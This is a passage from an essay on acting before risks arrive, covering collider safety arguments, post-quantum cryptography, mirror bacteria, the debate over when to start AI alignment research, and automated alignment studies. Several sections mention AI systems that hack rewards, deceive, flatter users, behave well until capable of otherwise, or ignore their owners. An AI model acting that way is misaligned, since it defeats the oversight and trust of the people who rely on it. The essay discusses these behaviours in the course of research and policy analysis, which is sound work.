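The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error, so a lower calculated risk would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the safety of particle colliders spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if that figure replaced the one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a million.

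Some evidence supports a one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a hundred and one in a thousand biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments also offer more opportunities for mistakes. A safety analysis for RHIC, an American collider, took about 30 steps to estimate a risk of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent.

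Nobody has comparable evidence for the other figure, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. The RHIC analysis illustrates the difficulty. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but only people on surviving planets can make that observation, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Correcting it lowered the estimated limit on the risk to less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw in the argument did not mean that the collider had been dangerous.

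The formula is therefore better at showing when a very low estimate is unreliable than at providing a better one. It also doesn't justify fearing every conceivable disaster, because a disaster without a plausible mechanism is no more likely than its opposite, as in Hansson's vaccine example. The formula applies equally to arguments that a catastrophe is almost certain, since allowing for mistakes usually lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones.

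Researchers can reduce the problem by finding separate arguments for the same conclusion. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have trapped similar ones inside the Earth, which has survived. Even if they could shed their charge, the analysis showed from the survival of dense stars that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly could not exist. A mistake in the theory of evaporation would not affect the evidence from the stars. Arguments that share an assumption provide much less protection, because one error can defeat them all.

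### Encryption against a machine that does not exist

Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used encryption method, works because a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers but would take impractically long to recover them from the product. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a fast way to recover them with a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, although nobody had one that could run his method.

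Shor's method factors a number by using a repeating pattern in remainders. For example, when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four repeat. Half the length of this pattern is two, and 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the length of the pattern quickly for numbers hundreds of digits long, which no known method lets an ordinary computer do.

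Cryptographers could use this result to work out which systems a large quantum computer would break, including the elliptic-curve methods that later became common, and which kinds of mathematics the result did not apply to. They could not use it to predict whether or when anyone would build one.

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a test of whether to worry before then. Let x be the number of years data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and z the number of years until someone has the machine. If x + y is greater than z, some data will be exposed. Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, migration will take 8, and the machine is 15 years away. A message sent with the old encryption at the end of year 8 must stay secret until year 18, but an eavesdropper who stored it can read it from year 15, three years too early. To prevent this, the migration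 would have to finish by year 5, so it should have started three years ago.

The reasoning depends on eavesdroppers storing messages that they cannot yet read. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already doing so, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, are mostly less urgent, because a machine built in 2040 cannot be used to impersonate someone in 2026. The weak point in Mosca's test is that nobody knows z. Planners can still estimate how likely the machine is to arrive within x + y years, and the economics of starting early or waiting depends on such estimates.

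### Breaking the defences early

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started work on new cryptographic standards in 2015, without waiting to see whether anyone would build a quantum computer able to break the existing ones. It called for submissions in 2016, and cryptographers assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries. In August 2024 the agency published three standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures. NIST (2024) urged organisations to adopt them immediately.

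ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In one version, an attacker sees many equations with the same unknown numbers, but each equation is slightly wrong. School algebra would find the unknowns if the equations were exact, but nobody knows a fast method that works despite the errors, even for a quantum computer. NIST also included SLH-DSA, which uses different mathematics, in case ML-DSA turned out to be vulnerable, just as physicists might look for a separate argument that a collider is safe in case the first is wrong.

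Researchers discovered that some of the candidates were insecure without needing a quantum computer. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a secret key for Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption candidate still under evaluation. Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* reports that their attack took less than an hour on one ordinary computer. The attack used a theorem about joining elliptic curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 without cryptography in mind.

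Both failures count in the competition's favour because they happened before either scheme became a standard. They also show how long a serious flaw can escape notice. SIKE's design dated from 2011, and the theorem used to break it was even older. Cryptographers therefore get real but one-sided feedback, since a successful attack proves that a scheme is weak, whereas years of failed attacks only make it more likely that the scheme is strong.

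### Where the preparation stands in late 2026

In December 2026 a quantum computer able to break current encryption was still under development. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million by using better algorithms and error correction. Existing machines had far fewer qubits than that, but the lower estimate shows that theoretical work can bring the danger closer even if the hardware does not improve.

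*Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that in March 2025 over 35 per cent of human web traffic through the internet company Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, while the move to post-quantum signatures was only beginning. American and British officials aim to complete the migration by the start of 2031. Data encrypted with older methods just before then, if it must stay secret for ten years, will be safe only if nobody has a quantum computer able to break that encryption before 2041. NIST noted in 2024 that some experts expected such a computer within a decade. If they are right, some of that data will be exposed for six or seven years.

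AI systems have started to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that its unreleased models had found. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems on which the two schemes rely. Its running time grows far more slowly with key length than that of earlier attacks. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the main claims have a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean.

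The algorithm is useless against the keys people use, because it requires so much computation from the start that it outperforms older attacks only on much larger keys. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), 21 outside researchers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan said the algorithm mattered only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more".

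The attack still weakens part of the case for the standards. Designers normally respond to a better attack by making keys longer, but the outside group found that under one way of scaling up the standards, longer keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than people had believed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more regular kind that both standards use for efficiency. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. The outside group expects improvements to the attack soon, and recommends continuing the migration, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace.

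A security engineer quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* said that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they apply to do not exist. This is true of any practical demonstration but less true of the mathematics, because other researchers can check a proof about how many steps an algorithm takes without running it, as they did with Shor's algorithm.

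On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said they had independently found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. According to the statement in Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's standards. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

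In Mosca's test, then, z should be the time until anyone can break the old encryption by any means, which could be shorter than the time until a quantum computer can. Without the details, outsiders cannot say how much shorter. But organisations that need to replace the old methods can adopt NIST's standards, because cryptographers spent years preparing for a different threat, the quantum computer. Those standards would not have been ready if NIST had waited for one to be built.

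Attacking defences early is also risky, because an attack that warns defenders can help thieves too. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

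### Bacteria in mirror image

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life uses the same forms, with proteins made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids and DNA containing right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who warned about the possibility in December 2024 thought it would take at least a decade.

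Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 colleagues published the warning in *Science* in 2024, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously seen making mirror organisms as a long-term goal. According to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, Kate Adamala had helped to lead a major American project on mirror cells. These scientists could still be wrong about the dangers of their own work, but they had no obvious professional reason to exaggerate them.

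The inference about mirror bacteria starts from biologists' observations. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The enzymes that break down biological material and the viruses that attack bacteria also depend on molecular shape. Chemists have been making individual mirror molecules for decades, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that these are attractive as drugs because the body does not readily break them down or mount an immune reaction to them. A bacterium made entirely of such molecules might therefore escape many of the checks that keep ordinary bacteria under control, in people and in the wild.

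The mirror molecules are stand-ins for a whole organism, and it is uncertain how well findings about them transfer. Unlike a drug, a bacterium has to feed itself and multiply. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. It could plausibly survive on simple nutrients that have no left-handed or right-handed form, but that does not show how well it would compete. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports another doubt, raised by British science advisers. Reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system, but they might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Biologists reply that a microbe can sometimes do harm just by multiplying unchecked in the body. Nobody can settle the matter by observation without making the organism.

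Those who issued the warning asked scientists not to make mirror bacteria and never assumed that the bacteria were coming, so they avoided the mistake that Nordmann found in writing about immortality. The argument-error formula also has a different practical effect here than it did for colliders. People might discover an error in a collider's safety argument through a disaster, whereas an error in the argument against mirror bacteria would leave the world without an organism that few people need, while chemists carry on making useful mirror molecules.

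Even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have supported experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, accept this reasoning. In June 2026 they concluded that producing mirror organisms failed their risk-benefit test. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, quotes their conclusion with approval but argues that the virus experiments fail the same test.

In practice, it is hard to decide where to stop, because work on mirror molecules or artificial cells can bring a mirror organism closer even when that is not its goal. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says that there is no established way to identify which research to restrict and which only to monitor. An overly broad rule would block useful medicines, but banning only the final step might come too late.

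Most of the decisions in 2025 and 2026 were voluntary. Scientists held conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and by May 2026, according to Mint, nobody had broken the moratorium. This is encouraging, but the moratorium has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium. Mint attributes the agreement partly to conditions that may not last: the field was small, no company had invested in the dangerous capability, and no government had committed itself to developing it first. A scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General also issued a warning in 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that US government documents now mention mirror organisms, which may be a step towards restrictions.

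In July 2026, researchers at the policy institute RAND published *Mirror Life*, a strategy for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating a mirror organism. They think containment could become impossible once the first one exists, so governments cannot wait for harms to appear before acting. This is the Collingridge dilemma at its most severe, because Collingridge's own remedy, keeping mistakes easy to correct, does not work if the first mistake is permanent.

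### Why the results are not equally strong

| Case | Relevant laws | Description of the threat | What people can test before it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb igniting the air | Well known, except for one reaction rate | A comparison of energy gained and lost, with the worst plausible rate | The calculation and its inputs |
| A quantum computer breaking encryption | Well known | A published algorithm, with an estimate of its cost | The new encryption, which anyone can attack |
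| Mirror bacteria spreading | General biological knowledge, with many exceptions | A chain of plausible steps, without reliable numbers | Mirror molecules, but not the whole organism |

The physicists reached the firmest conclusion because they could assign a worst plausible value to their unknown quantity. Biology offers few such limits. Nobody can set an upper bound on how well a mirror bacterium could find food and show that it would starve even then, or set a lower bound and show that it would still spread. The case for preventing mirror bacteria rests on a plausible mechanism, the severe and irreversible harm they could do, and the judgment that little would be lost by not making them.

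Cryptographers have the best feedback because Shor described what one future attacker could do, and thousands of people can attack a proposed defence years in advance. But nobody has proved ML-KEM secure against every possible quantum algorithm, and the discoveries of 2026 show that the list of known attacks can grow.

Researchers on future AI systems can also attack their proposed defences now, using present-day models, but they have no equally precise description of the future system. Theorems about agents that seek power do not provide one, since a real machine may not satisfy their assumptions. A defence that withstands every attack by today's models has therefore been tested only against a stand-in for the future system. The tests that Rainbow and SIKE failed were of the actual schemes that people had proposed to use.

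## Models of whether to start now or wait

An organisation can use Mosca's inequality to work out when to start replacing its encryption, given estimates of how long the job will take and when a quantum computer will be able to break the current encryption. Anyone deciding when to study future AI systems needs similar estimates, but has far less to base them on and may also be wrong about what work will be needed. The economist Robin Hanson concludes that most of this research should wait.

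### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson expects AI to matter a great deal eventually. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but that people would know more later and have more to spend if they saved in the meantime. A million dollars invested at 5 per cent a year grows to about $2.65 million in 20 years, and whoever spends it then may be able to examine the systems they are trying to make safe.

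Hanson restated the argument in 2022, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* He wrote that knowing concrete details has usually been the key to controlling past systems. If a taxi firm hires an AI to schedule its cars and the AI stops sending them to waiting passengers, the firm will soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage by ignoring its owners, but societies already have experience of managers and generals who stage coups. He had made a similar comparison in 2017, when he argued that firms and governments are more powerful than any individual, and in some ways smarter, yet law, competition and politics mostly keep them under control.

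He allows one main exception, a possibility that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated since the 2000s under the name "foom". In this scenario, a small team makes a big improvement to its AI, which helps find further improvements, and within hours or months the system is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Nobody would have time to respond, so only work done beforehand could help.

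Hanson thinks foom is unlikely because innovation is rarely so "lumpy", his word for progress that comes in large jumps. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Lumpiness affects the value of early work even if the average wait stays the same. If human-level AI depends on a single discovery that takes 200 years on average, it has about a half per cent chance of arriving next year, which might justify some preparation now. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it will probably arrive close to year 200, and people will see it coming.

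Some people told AI Impacts that even if AI was far away, it made sense to start building a field of trained researchers. Hanson replied that founding a field to study nuclear war would have been silly in the year 1000. He thought people should start building a field only when the time until they need it roughly matches the time it takes to build. He also worried that the public would learn to ignore warnings about AI if it heard too many too soon. He still wanted a few people to keep watch and alert everyone else.

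Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the case for waiting in March 2016, when he said that worrying about killer robots today was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. As Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016), Ng accepted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about. He did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, but he did not want to join one.

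Hanson's argument is strongest if progress is both gradual and slow, but gradual progress can be fast. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can manage doubles every seven months. At that rate, agents would go from tasks of an hour to tasks of a working month in a little over four years, without any sudden jump. Hanson answered a similar objection in 2019 by saying that waiting still makes sense if the warning is long enough and resources can move to the problem quickly enough. That condition is reasonable, but he had no measurements of how long the warning would last or how quickly researchers could use it.

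Hanson's argument also loses force as concrete systems appear. By 2026 anyone could watch an AI agent run experiments or work through a company's software for hours, which nobody could do in 2019. His reasoning now favours working on failures that current systems already show. It still supports waiting on failures that would appear only in much more capable systems, provided people can observe those failures safely when they occur.

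### Replies from Russell, Alexander and Dai

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

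The asteroid example shows that a distant problem can be urgent, which is enough to answer Ng. It is a weaker reply to Hanson, who objects that early AI researchers cannot be confident they are working on the right thing. Astronomers could be confident of that, because they would know the asteroid's path and arrival date.

The blogger Scott Alexander addressed that complaint in 2015. His critics had imagined Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945 and advising people to lock their punch cards in a box. Alexander replied that the early work was to identify problems that would affect broad classes of machine, whatever their details, and that nobody was proposing to write a conscience for a machine of 2075. One such problem was that a system that learns from rewards may find a way to get the reward without doing the task. Another was the difficulty of making sensible decisions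 about tiny chances of enormous payoffs, as in Pascal's Wager. Philosophers had worked on the wager for 345 years without a general solution, so the 25 years that surveys then suggested might not be long. Alexander also doubted that people could wait and observe, because a system might behave well until it was capable enough to do otherwise.

Some of his examples have stayed more relevant than others. Companies train AI models with rewards, and in 2026 researchers routinely measure how often models exploit the reward instead of doing what the user wants. Pascal's Wager has so far been much less relevant to how real systems behave. Early work seems more likely to stay relevant when it depends on a general feature that developers have strong reasons to keep, such as learning from rewards.

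Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued in 2019 that there were reasons for urgency even without foom. Alignment may make a system more expensive to design and run, so unaligned systems that arrived first could outcompete aligned ones. The safest approaches might also require answers to philosophical questions that could take a century to settle. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and said that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time.

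Dai's most damaging objection was that waiting may not make more research possible later. A researcher who does no alignment work this year does not create an extra researcher later. A funder can save money, but if the danger becomes obvious, many other people will offer money too, and qualified researchers may be scarcer than cash. A saved dollar could then earn interest and still buy less useful work than it would have bought earlier.

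In 2023 Hanson repeated the historical comparison with a different date, saying that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts this but objects that nobody in 1500 faced a technology that might arrive within a decade or two and wipe out humanity if it escaped control. The point about timing is stronger than the point about stakes, because high stakes do not make premature research useful.

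### Which early work keeps its value

Toby Ord had already set out the reasons for starting early and for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spent a decade on making self-improving AI safe might then discover that she could have achieved more by starting later, because another danger mattered more, she had studied the wrong part of AI, or ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

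Ord gives four reasons to act early:

- Course setting: a movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if someone corrects it sooner.
- Self-improvement: people and organisations benefit for longer from skills they acquire early.
- Growth: someone who recruits others early may gain far more labour than they spend. Ord thinks that an hour could very well produce a hundred later hours.
- Serial depth: builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, and some research has to happen in the same kind of sequence.

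He was least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. His rough guess was that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much if done then rather than later. He offered no data for these estimates. They do show why "should people start now?" is too broad a question, because the value of starting now rather than later could differ a hundredfold between kinds of work.

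Ord also admits that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Researchers may need to study a specific problem to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect, or to attract recruits, who would probably lose interest if the work stayed abstract. A technical paper that seems premature as a solution may therefore still be worthwhile for setting the direction of research or building the field.

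### A break-even calculation

A simple model can show how these considerations interact. It is an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Suppose a funder can spend a dollar on research today or invest it and spend the proceeds in T years, when people need the results. Spending early wins if

p × m > (1 + r)^T

where p is the chance that the early work still applies, m is how much more a dollar of it achieves than a dollar of late work, provided that it does apply, and r is the annual return on savings.

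At a 5 per cent return, a dollar saved for 20 years grows to 2.65 dollars. If early work has a 30 per cent chance of still applying by then, m must exceed 2.65 ÷ 0.3, or about 8.8. If the wait is only 5 years and the chance is 60 per cent, the saved dollar grows to 1.28 dollars and m must exceed about 2.1. The shorter wait and the better odds contribute about equally to the difference, since each roughly halves the advantage early work needs.

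An ordinary experiment that could be repeated later with better equipment is unlikely to have an m above 8.8. Work that trains researchers, or a first step that later steps depend on, is more likely to exceed that value. Ord's guesses can be treated as values of p × m. Starting now is better than waiting 20 years only if p × m is above 2.65, and his guesses are less than 0.1 for specific research and 10 for growth and course setting. Dai's objection also fits the model, because if money is plentiful and researchers are scarce in the future, late spending is worth less and m is higher.

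The model assumes that the funder knows T. If the technology arrives early, the savings may still be unspent when people need the results. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that this kind of uncertainty favours earlier work, other things being equal. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the saved money comes too late to help, and that early work is worth the same either way. The expected value of saving then falls by a quarter, so in the 20-year example m has to exceed 6.6 instead of 8.8.

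A funder can also divide its money between the two options. The first few researchers on a neglected problem probably each achieve more than the thousandth, so the same estimates can justify funding a small programme now and saving a large sum for later. This is consistent with Hanson's wish for a few people to keep watch, and he disagrees with the field about how many people that should be.

### How reliable are estimates of the wait?

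Long-range technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel later judged that the forecasts about computing and communications had done much better than the rest. That is mildly encouraging for AI, although most of those forecasts extended trends that were already visible, and predicting the date of something unprecedented is harder. Forecasts about AI have been far too optimistic. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, hoped to make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language and reason.

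Hanson, by contrast, told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He distrusted the usual answer of 40 or 50 years because it changed with the wording of the question. When a survey asked researchers when most people would lose their jobs to machines, rather than when computers could do almost everything, they gave dates about twice as far off.

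The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks specialists and people with strong forecasting records for predictions. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

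Applied to the break-even model, with a 5 per cent return and p fixed at 0.3, those dates give very different answers:

| Year of AGI | Wait from 2026 | Value of one saved dollar | Advantage early work needs (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 13 years | $1.89 | 6.3 |
| 2050 | 24 years | $3.23 | 10.8 |
| 2065 | 39 years | $6.70 | 22.3 |

The real spread is wider, because p would probably be higher for the near date and lower for the distant one. Even a funder who trusted the experts completely would not know whether a given project was worthwhile.

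The expected wait has hardly shortened in twelve years. In the survey that Ord cited in 2014, the date given for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, 26 years away. The 2026 median was 24 years away. The comparison is loose because the two surveys defined their milestones differently, but it suggests that people's estimates of T can stay much the same while the technology changes enormously. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 35 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within 20 years, which Hanson dismissed as crazy and extreme in his 2019 exchange with Dai. The panel's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI, a somewhat easier milestone, by 2039. That is below Christiano's figure but far from Hanson's century.

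AI has recently come close to one short-range forecast months early and proved another wrong. The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would hack it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts.

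T should measure the time until somebody needs the research, which may come well before AGI. People already need research on defences against AI systems that can break into company networks, even though two results on narrow tests do not prove that AGI will arrive before 2050.

### Will later labour be cheaper?

Hanson assumed that saved money would earn interest. A newer possible reason to wait is that AI systems may be able to do the research for much less money. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this by having AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the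 literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared the scores.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also improved results on an unseen benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method outperformed the human methods on all seven failures that the human ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average.

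An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost roughly $130, excluding the processors for training and the initial literature review. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an AI workforce could also make repeated attempts cheaply. If late labour cost a thirty-seventh as much as early labour, m in the five-year example would have to exceed about 80 instead of 2.1.

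For this kind of work, though, the agents are already available, so nobody needs to wait for the price to fall. The study also shows how much the agents relied on earlier research. People had written the benchmarks that the agents used to test their methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the problem that the agents solved fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. They ran this trial only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but early research seems to complement cheap later labour at least as much as it substitutes for it.

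The agents had a score as constant feedback, but there is much less feedback on choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose one proposal from each pair of AI-written safety proposals and compared the choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

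The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. Nobody knows which proposals would have worked, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts rather than success. The experts also found the task hard. Their estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before they discussed the proposals, a step the models did not have, and Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with confident ratings and clear differences in score. The result is therefore weak evidence about how far models trail people, but better evidence that neither can yet judge safety research very reliably from a proposal.

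*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in AI research more generally. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models often picked the right topics and general methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers used. A proposal can be good without matching human choices, but in blind reviews experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Chen's agents had proposed many effective concrete methods, and the obvious difference is that they could test each one and try again.

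*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with leaving alignment to future AI researchers. Someone eventually has to judge, from many indirect experiments, whether the next system is safe to release, with no known correct answer to check that judgment against. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks convincing, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people cannot see. Agents that share the same training may also repeat one another's errors, so a hundred studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. These problems could arise even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

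Their paper is an argument and does not measure how often such errors occur. Human research has the same weakness to some degree, and better methods for checking AI work might reduce it. But somebody has to develop these methods before people can safely rely on AI labour, which makes this one of the clearer cases of Ord's serial depth.

More agents will not necessarily shorten the sequence, either. Chen's agents could try hundreds of methods because each took only half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and Chen and colleagues expect researchers to need many long runs to observe them reliably. If those failures first appear in systems that are almost ready for release, a funder who has saved for 20 years could run out of time to study them, however many agents the money can buy.

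## Historical cases of acting before a technology arrived

Knowing how often early preparation for a distant threat has helped would be useful to a funder choosing between research now and research later. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for people who had worked on a severe and complicated problem decades ahead, when few scientists shared their concern and they had neither similar problems to learn from nor feedback on their progress. He found no clear example in 10 to 20 hours of searching, though six cases seemed worth a closer look.

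### Twenty leads, half an hour each

Korzekwa collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. He spent about half an hour on each and scored it out of ten on seven criteria. The criteria were based on a list of features that Alexander Berger, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought made AI safety work seem unlikely to succeed.

| Criterion | What earns a high mark | Weight |
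|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes along the way | 10 |
| Complex prediction | The solution depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | The threat was unlike earlier ones | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was of global importance | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Few other scientists supported the effort | 2 |
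| Specificity | The solution was of little use for anything else | 2 |

The final score is a weighted average, with the first two criteria accounting for 30/44 of the weight. Two cases that Katja Grace had already studied in depth served as comparisons. The physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to deal with the danger of nuclear weapons scored highest overall, at 7.24, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering scored 5.70. Among the new cases, early warnings about antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, followed by Open Quantum Safe, a project on post-quantum cryptography. The average, including the two comparison cases, was 5.6.

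The scores measure how closely a case resembles early work on AI risk. People can act early and alone on a bad forecast, so a high score does not mean that they were right. *The Population Bomb*, for example, the 1968 book in which Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine, scored 5.99, higher than Asilomar.

The cases differed most from work on AI in how much feedback people had. The average mark was 3.8 and none was above 7, so nearly everyone had a fair amount of feedback, even in cases where Korzekwa had expected almost none. Planners preparing New Orleans for a storm like Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss army, planning a mountain refuge against invasion, could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

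AI Impacts offers two interpretations of the finding that past cases had plenty of feedback. Feedback may be abundant in general, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect to find some too. Or AI may be one of the rare problems where feedback is scarce, because people might have only one chance to control a very capable system. Both interpretations predict the same pattern in past cases, so the marks don't show which is right. A more mundane possibility is that people mostly attempt problems on which they can tell whether they are making progress.

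Korzekwa acknowledged that the scores were rough. He gave each case a range as well as a best guess, and more than half of the cases would have scored higher than Szilárd's at the top of their ranges.

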